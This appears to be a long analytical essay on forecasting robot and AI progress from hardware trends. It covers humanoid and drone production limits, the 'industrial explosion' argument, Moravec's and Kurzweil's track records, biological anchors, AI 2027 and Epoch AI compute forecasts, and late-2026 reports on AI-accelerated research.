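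Reducers are also easier to scale up than chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometers rather than nanometers and don't need clean rooms. Current expansion plans should at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Humanoid production would have to double five times to reach the present ceiling. At its recent pace, that would take about two and a half years, and the ceiling should have risen by then.

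### How many robots by 2030?

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand for them nearly unlimited. Wars offer some precedents. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Annual growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar acceleration in robot production from the end of 2027 would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

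Estimates based on factories and reducers are lower, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. The table shows yearly production rates at the end of 2030 under this scenario.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | over 20 million |
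| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The lower numbers are more believable for humanoids, since the wartime comparison doesn't identify which part would run out. Drone production can grow faster because workshops can assemble drones. Ukraine's makers of small attack drones started in workshops without production lines and reached an output of over 2 million a year.

Even 10 million humanoids would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. The scenario also depends on a jump in robots' abilities by the end of 2027, and they are still unreliable at most tasks. Without that jump, weak demand will probably limit production before a shortage of reducers does.

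### AI that designs chips

Most of these forecasts assume that people run the factories and design the products. AI could change that, most likely starting with chip design, because that work is almost entirely digital. Google has used AlphaChip, a reinforcement-learning system, to arrange circuits on several generations of its TPUs, although other researchers dispute that it beats good conventional software. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU and found a way to schedule work that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Better chips would make it possible to train better models, which could then design still better chips.

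Manufacturing limits how fast this loop can run. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and one to manufacture and test. Halving the design time would shorten the cycle from three years to two, but even if design took no time, the cycle would still take a year. Better designs can get more out of each wafer and memory stack, but they don't increase the number available.

Software improvements avoid most of this delay because they run on existing chips. Better software made AMD's MI355X 19 times as fast on one model within a few months, and AI agents can increasingly do this work themselves. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Demand has still risen, because video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. So far, greater efficiency has not reduced the number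 of chips that companies want to buy.

### Robots that build robots

Robot arms already help build other robots, and capable humanoids could take over more of the work. This would save little in final assembly. If 40,000 to 120,000 people can build 10 million humanoids a year, each worker builds 83 to 250 robots a year. At an annual wage of $40,000, assembly labor costs $160 to $480 per robot. Most of the potential saving is in labor earlier in the supply chain, where people make gears and motors, refine metals, and build the factories.

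*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) extends that argument to the point where robots can do all physical work. It argues that robot factories could then build more robot factories, and physical production would grow faster and faster. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the essay and calls it a rough research note. Forethought expects this growth to begin after AI has automated mental work, which is easier to automate and uses software that can be copied instantly. The essay describes three stages.

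| Stage | What happens | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | AI plans production and advises workers as they work | one-time gain of about 10 times |
| Autonomous robot factories | robots replace human workers and build more robots | doubling in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | microscopic machines build larger things | doubling in days or weeks |

The tenfold gain in the first stage is the product of three guesses. Better advice brings ordinary workers closer to the best ones (2 times), better planning brings ordinary companies closer to the best ones (3 times), and office workers replaced by AI move into manual jobs (2 times). The threefold gain from planning is doubtful, since the best companies may be ahead partly because they have better equipment, which advice cannot supply. Producing ten times as much would also take far more materials and power.

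Forethought estimates the one-year doubling time in two ways. The first divides the value of a factory's equipment by the value the factory produces in a year. US manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and produced $2.6 trillion of value with it, so they could in principle have reproduced their capital in about two years. Forethought assumes that very capable AI managers would cut this time by a factor of 2 to 4.

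The second is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive as an average worker earning $40,000, would produce $240,000 of value a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories quickly, which raises the estimate to one or two years, though free AI labor might reduce it to about one year. The essay is not entirely consistent, since its appendix also gives an estimate of "a few years".

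### Would growth keep accelerating?

The most dramatic part of the argument is the acceleration. As manufacturers make more of a product they usually learn to make it more cheaply, and if robots cost half as much to build, the robot population can grow twice as fast. From studies of other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes T years and the growth rate doubles after every n doublings, the total time for all later growth is finite:

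T + T·2^(−1/n) + T·2^(−2/n) + … = T / (1 − 2^(−1/n)).

With T = 1, the sum is 2 years for n = 1, 4.8 years for n = 3 and 7.7 years for n = 5. Growth would stop at some physical limit, which Forethought puts at about 100 trillion humanoids, assuming they run on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. That is 30 doublings from today, which would take less than eight years under this formula.

The result depends on every necessary input getting cheaper to make at a similar rate. If the number of factories making advanced chips, for example, could never double in less than two years, thirty doublings would take at least 60 years, however quickly robots learned to make everything else. Forethought acknowledges that a single type of equipment could hold back the whole process if it improved slowly and had no substitute. Its estimate from US manufacturing doesn't capture this problem because it averages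 over all factories, while the scarcest input limits overall growth.

A related objection is that factories take too long to build. Doubling in five months would require new factories within weeks, and Forethought accepts that this would be extremely expensive without new technology. It replies that ambitious projects have finished in under a year, and that owners could at first convert existing factories. The evidence from China supports this reply for assembly plants, but TSMC's schedule shows that the reply doesn't hold for chip factories, and robots cannot work without chips.

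The best reply to the scarcest-input objection is that scarcity makes people look for alternatives. TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years once customers wanted it, and robot makers are already using less memory. Manufacturers can also divert scarce inputs from other uses. AI chips used only 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so they could use eight times as many before any new factory opened, at the expense of phones and computers. That would allow three doublings, which is plenty for the next few years but only a tenth of the thirty that the industrial explosion requires.

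## How well have forecasts based on hardware done?

Forecasters who extrapolated computing power have sometimes come within a few years of the right date. They have done worse at predicting what machines would be able to do with that power. Machines could converse fluently earlier than the best-known forecast predicted, but robots that can do simple household chores are more than 15 years late.

### Moravec and the retina

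*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina. A retina checks about a million points for edges and movement ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions per check, so a computer would need 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second to do the same work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions a second. Moravec, a roboticist, expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach that speed before 2030.

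The estimate for the brain had already risen a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls a figure of 10^12 in 1974, from counting switching operations, and 10^13 in the mid-1980s, from scaling up the retina by number of neurons instead of volume. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold error moves the predicted date by only ten years.

The hardware forecast has held up well, with three years still to go. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave figures that work out to 130 trillion calculations a second per $1,000 for a Google computer and 500 trillion for a newer NVIDIA chip. Both beat Moravec's target. NVIDIA's H100, at $34,000, falls a little short because it performs about 58 trillion 8-bit operations a second per $1,000. These operations are also simpler than the instructions Moravec had in mind, such as adding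 two ten-digit numbers.

Moravec's forecast for memory has done much worse. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could carry out per second, and Moravec expected a brain-sized machine to need 100 terabytes. NVIDIA's Jetson T5000 computer for robots does 258 trillion 16-bit operations a second but has only 128 gigabytes of memory, or one byte for every 2,000 operations per second. It has more than twice the computing speed that Moravec thought a human-like robot would need, but about one 780th of the memory.

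### Lizards by 2010

In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec used the hardware forecast to predict four generations of robots, each with the computing power of a more intelligent animal than the one before. The first would arrive by 2010 and the last by 2040.

| Generation | Instructions a second | Comparable animal | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 billion | lizard | simple chores, following a program |
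| Second | 100 billion | mouse | learning from rewards and penalties |
| Third | 5 trillion | monkey | learning quickly by rehearsing in simulation |
| Fourth | 100 trillion | human | abstract reasoning |

Moravec predicted that the first generation of robots would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Robot vacuums are now common, but in February 2026 Rivière and Denain found that robots could take out the trash only in a laboratory, under severe constraints. A T5000 has about 50,000 times the computing power that Moravec allotted to this job.

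The article's predictions about methods were much more accurate. As it predicted, robots now learn from rewards and by rehearsing in simulation. The 1998 paper also predicted that large computers "at the factory" would train the software and copy the results into robots with modest processors, which is how developers work today. The main error was to assume that a robot with enough computing power would soon have matching skills.

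Moravec had good reasons for that assumption. From 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second, because as prices fell, more research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought those computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. When researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, programs quickly improved at reading text, recognizing speech and steering cars. This was evidence that hardware had been holding AI back, but not that it was the only obstacle.

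*Rise of the Robots* also says that its claim about the importance of computing power would be proved wrong if any human or animal skill still eluded robots once they had enough power to match the whole brain. Measured by arithmetic speed alone, computers now have that much power, yet household chores still elude robots. A defender of Moravec could answer that robots still lack the memory, or that developers have had too little time with such fast computers, though the second reply will weaken each year.

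### Kurzweil's missed target

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the brain at 10^16 calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. It forecasts that this much computing would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. Computing per dollar would have to grow 100,000-fold between those dates, doubling every ten months. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025.

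*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), from the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, uses Kurzweil's own data to show that the best machine of 2023 fell short of his forecast by a factor of about 100. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s, while the newsletter's most likely figure is 10^15 to 10^16. The gap arises because Kurzweil extrapolated an acceleration. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years, then every 18 months, then every 12, and his forecast needed the doubling time to keep shrinking. Moravec noticed the same acceleration, but his 1999 article allowed 30 to 40 years for a millionfold improvement, which requires a doubling only every 18 months to two years.

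Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people chatting with it could not tell it from a human. This forecast has done much better than the one about hardware. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which nearly 500 people chatted with a person and a language model at the same time, then chose which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular human character, and 36% of the time without those instructions.

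The conversations lasted 5 or 15 minutes. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on a stricter version of the test. In October 2025 forecasters on Metaculus (2022), a site that combines many people's predictions, gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass it before 2030.

Kurzweil's forecast came close to the right date, but developers got there by training language models on text rather than by copying the brain as he had described. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument that brain scanners were improving exponentially, so scientists would understand the brain well enough to copy its methods in software by the time the hardware was ready. AI Impacts objects that he never measured software progress in years, so his argument doesn't show that the software would arrive in time.

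AI developers also made up for the missing hardware by spending more. Kurzweil and Moravec both asked what $1,000 would buy, and Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when so many real humans were available. But a company can copy a trained model and rent it to millions of users, which justifies spending billions on training. A robot maker can also spread the cost of training across many robots, but each robot needs its own motors, sensors and usually its own computer. Cheap hardware therefore matters more for robots than it did for chatbots.

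Kurzweil's wider record is mixed. Volunteers assessed 172 predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 and judged 42% true and 46% false. Of 105 predictions for 2019, 24% were true and 67% false. Many of the 2009 predictions came true later, so he was often right about the direction but too optimistic about the date. Faster computers also did not bring faster economic growth. According to Letters from Prometheus, US productivity grew 36% from 1990 to 2004 but only 18% from 2005 to 2019.

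### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. If it holds, the success of chatbots is weak evidence of when robots will become useful, even though both run on similar chips.

Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect how animals see and move, while abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old. The 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and hand-eye coordination on the peaks.

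*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), a newsletter article for Epoch AI, gives a more careful version of this argument. The brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so evolution cannot have set each connection individually. It must have shaped the brain's structure and how it learns, and it had the most time to improve these for skills that are old and vital to survival.

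Current AI systems already use more computing power and data than a brain does, so Erdil concludes that the brain's advantage must come from better algorithms, especially for perception and movement. We overlook how hard these skills are because nearly everyone is good at them. Mathematics looks harder because people vary far more in it. As a rough forecasting rule, Erdil suggests that the larger the gap between an average person and the best at a task, the sooner AI is likely to do it.

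On that basis, Erdil expected AI to automate much of research and software engineering before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Two years later, that order looks right. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, in October 2026. Meanwhile, Physical Intelligence illustrates the paradox with a list of robot challenges that includes spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and turning socks inside out.

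AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argued in January 2026 that nobody had ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, and once they leave those out, the remaining tasks are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other. The essay also argued that AI reasoning in open-ended fields like scientific research was still far from solved, a claim that now looks wrong.

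The best counterexample to Moravec's paradox is computer vision. Recognizing objects was once a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines, until GPUs and deep learning brought a sudden breakthrough around 2012. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, in which case jobs that depend on manual skill would be less safe from automation than the paradox suggests.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve evolution, is that AI learns fastest where examples are plentiful and a computer can check the answers. A program can check a proof or test a piece of code, but checking whether a robot has cleaned a pan takes physical equipment and time, and robot data is scarce. If Erdil is right, robots will need better algorithms, but if data and checking explain most of the gap, large fleets of robots and better simulators could close it. Both explanations fit the record so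 far, and neither predicts how long the gap will last.

### Biological anchors

The researcher Ajeya Cotra extended Moravec's method in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". Moravec had asked how fast a computer must be to run a human-like mind, whereas Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train one. She then asked when a developer could afford that much computing, given trends in chip prices, software and spending.

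One anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. Erdil multiplies 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second by the about one billion seconds in 30 years, which gives 10^23 to 10^25 operations. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had done about 10^41 operations. Training compute has recently grown 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate going from 10^24 to 10^41 operations would take 28 years. With better chips alone, at 1.35-fold a year, it would take 130 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of anchor and on how long spending can keep growing. Cotra's median date for AI that transforms the economy was about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

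Developers have already passed the lowest anchor. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, at least 50 times the computation in a human upbringing by Erdil's figures, and it did not transform the economy. Most specialized robot models are still within or below Erdil's range for an upbringing. π0.5 took about 6 × 10^22 operations to train, so its weaknesses do not yet show that a lifetime's worth of computing is too little for a robot.

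### AI 2027's compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates its own development within about three years. Dean (2025) supplied its hardware estimates in *Compute Forecast* and expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would make 1.65 times as much chip area, for combined growth of about 2.25 times a year.

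| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | over 15 million (Epoch AI) |
| Annual growth of the stock | 2.25 times | 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026 (Epoch AI) |
| Rubin's dense 16-bit speed | 6 PFLOP/s | 4.0 PFLOP/s (NVIDIA) |
| Main limits on production | packaging and HBM | packaging, then HBM |

The stock was probably a little smaller than expected at the end of 2025, but it has since grown faster. If it grew 2.6-fold a year from 15 million, it would reach 39 million by the end of 2026, just under Dean's forecast of 40 million, and 101 million by the end of 2027. At 2.25-fold growth, it would reach only 76 million by the end of 2027. The forecast is nearly on track, although the memory shortage could easily slow growth in 2027.

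Dean's forecast for Rubin was partly lucky. The chip is a third slower than Dean forecast at 16 bits, but at 8 bits it is almost nine times as fast as an H100, compared with the six times Dean expected. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents at 8 bits, so NVIDIA's decision to favor lower-precision numbers helps the forecast.

Even a perfect hardware forecast would not confirm the rest of the scenario. Dean also expects the leading company to be able to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its computing power. This calculation of how many copies would fit on the chips assumes that such a model will exist, and Dean describes this part as far more conditional on the scenario's rapid progress than the estimates of chip supply.

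The compute forecast does not depend on any assumption about robots. In the scenario, robots spread after superintelligent AI has taken over research and can direct factories, much as in the industrial explosion. On that view, chips lead to better robots only through better digital AI.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more cautious. It assumes that AI progress comes mainly from more computing and that current trends will continue unless there is a clear reason for them to stop. On those assumptions, the largest models in 2030 would use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest in 2025, and the capacity of the world's leading AI chips would grow 2.3-fold a year.

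Training compute cannot outgrow the chip supply at these rates for long. Five years of 2.3-fold annual growth would multiply capacity by 64, so a training run with 1,000 times the compute would need nearly 16 times as large a share of it. Epoch estimates that one frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's capacity while it was under way. If a run in 2030 took equally long, its share would be about 39%. A developer could perhaps manage that once, but after 2030 training compute could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

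To forecast capabilities, Epoch extrapolates only benchmarks on which AI is already improving, and it wisely calls the result a minimum. Epoch gave proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which more computing had not yet helped, and AI did this within about a year. Forecasts made this way can miss sudden advances, including any in robotics.

The report covers software, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, but has no chapter on robots. It forecasts that the physical side of scientific research will advance proportionally less than the digital side by 2030. For example, any drug that regulators approve by then is already in development, because clinical trials take years.

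### Forecasts for physical work

In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, based on experience of how long technology takes to deploy rather than on hardware trends. He expected no robot that could find its way around almost any American home before 2026, even as a laboratory demonstration, and no affordable one before 2035. He also predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. These dates still look reasonable. But he expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo began offering one years earlier, although its cars still get advice from people.

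Jacob Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* made the opposite kind of forecast. It argued at the start of 2026 that by the end of the year robots could handle objects at human speed, with 90% reliability across general real-world tasks. Rintamaki reasoned that developers could scale up many things at once, including simulation, internet video, first-person recordings and the computing a robot does before it acts. The company 1X had used only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of remote-controlled robot data, and Rintamaki thought both could grow more than a hundredfold in 2026.

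With less than four weeks left, the forecast looks almost certain to fail. The data did become available, as Generalist trained GEN-1 on over 500,000 hours of it, more than five times what a hundredfold increase in 1X's video would give. But π0.7 succeeds at only 60–80% of new tasks, and most robots are still several times slower than people. Rintamaki admits that tests of general reliability are primitive, so nobody could score the forecast exactly.

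Metaculus, which runs a robotics series with Epoch AI, hosts several more forecasts. The personal computer estimate comes from its question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

| Question | Forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| When will robots be able to build a personal computer on their own? | August 2030 | June 2026 |
| Will a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks cost $20,000 by 2030? | 74% | July 2026 |
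| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | December 2026 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | December 2026 |
| Will an army deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | December 2026 |

Only 19 people forecast the date for the computer and 16 the date for the house, so the forecasts are weak evidence of what informed people think. The dates are also ambitious, since no robot had attempted to wire a desktop computer by February 2026. For the $20,000 robot, Metaculus lists falling Chinese prices among the reasons for optimism. Many robots already cost less than $20,000, so the price is easier to believe than the ability to learn.

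*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could keep itself going, and even grow, if every human died. It would need to run power plants, chip factories and mines, probably with robots. Cotra thinks this is close, while Lee thinks it may never happen. They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but have never written down. More chips would help little with these skills unless robots could learn them by watching or practicing.

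Some widely cited forecasts leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records.

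### When AI does the research

All these forecasts could go wrong in a new way if AI starts to speed up AI research, because progress would then depend less on the supply of chips. Two reports from late 2026 disagree about whether this has begun.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed.

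In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing and investment. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

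Both reports could be right, since the companies may use AI differently and the measures differ. METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's description of itself, but it covers only one company and a kind of task that AI is especially good at. Writing code faster speeds up research only until researchers run out of chips for their experiments.

By Epoch AI's long-run figures, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, with better software contributing a factor of 3. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the speed of progress would require roughly 150-fold growth a year. Software would have to contribute a factor of about 37 if training compute kept growing at the same rate. Better chips would then account for about 6% of progress instead of 12%, so a forecast based on their trend would be even less useful for predicting digital AI.

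Robots would gain less from such a speed-up. AI could write better simulators and training programs within days, but engineers would still have to test the results on real machines.
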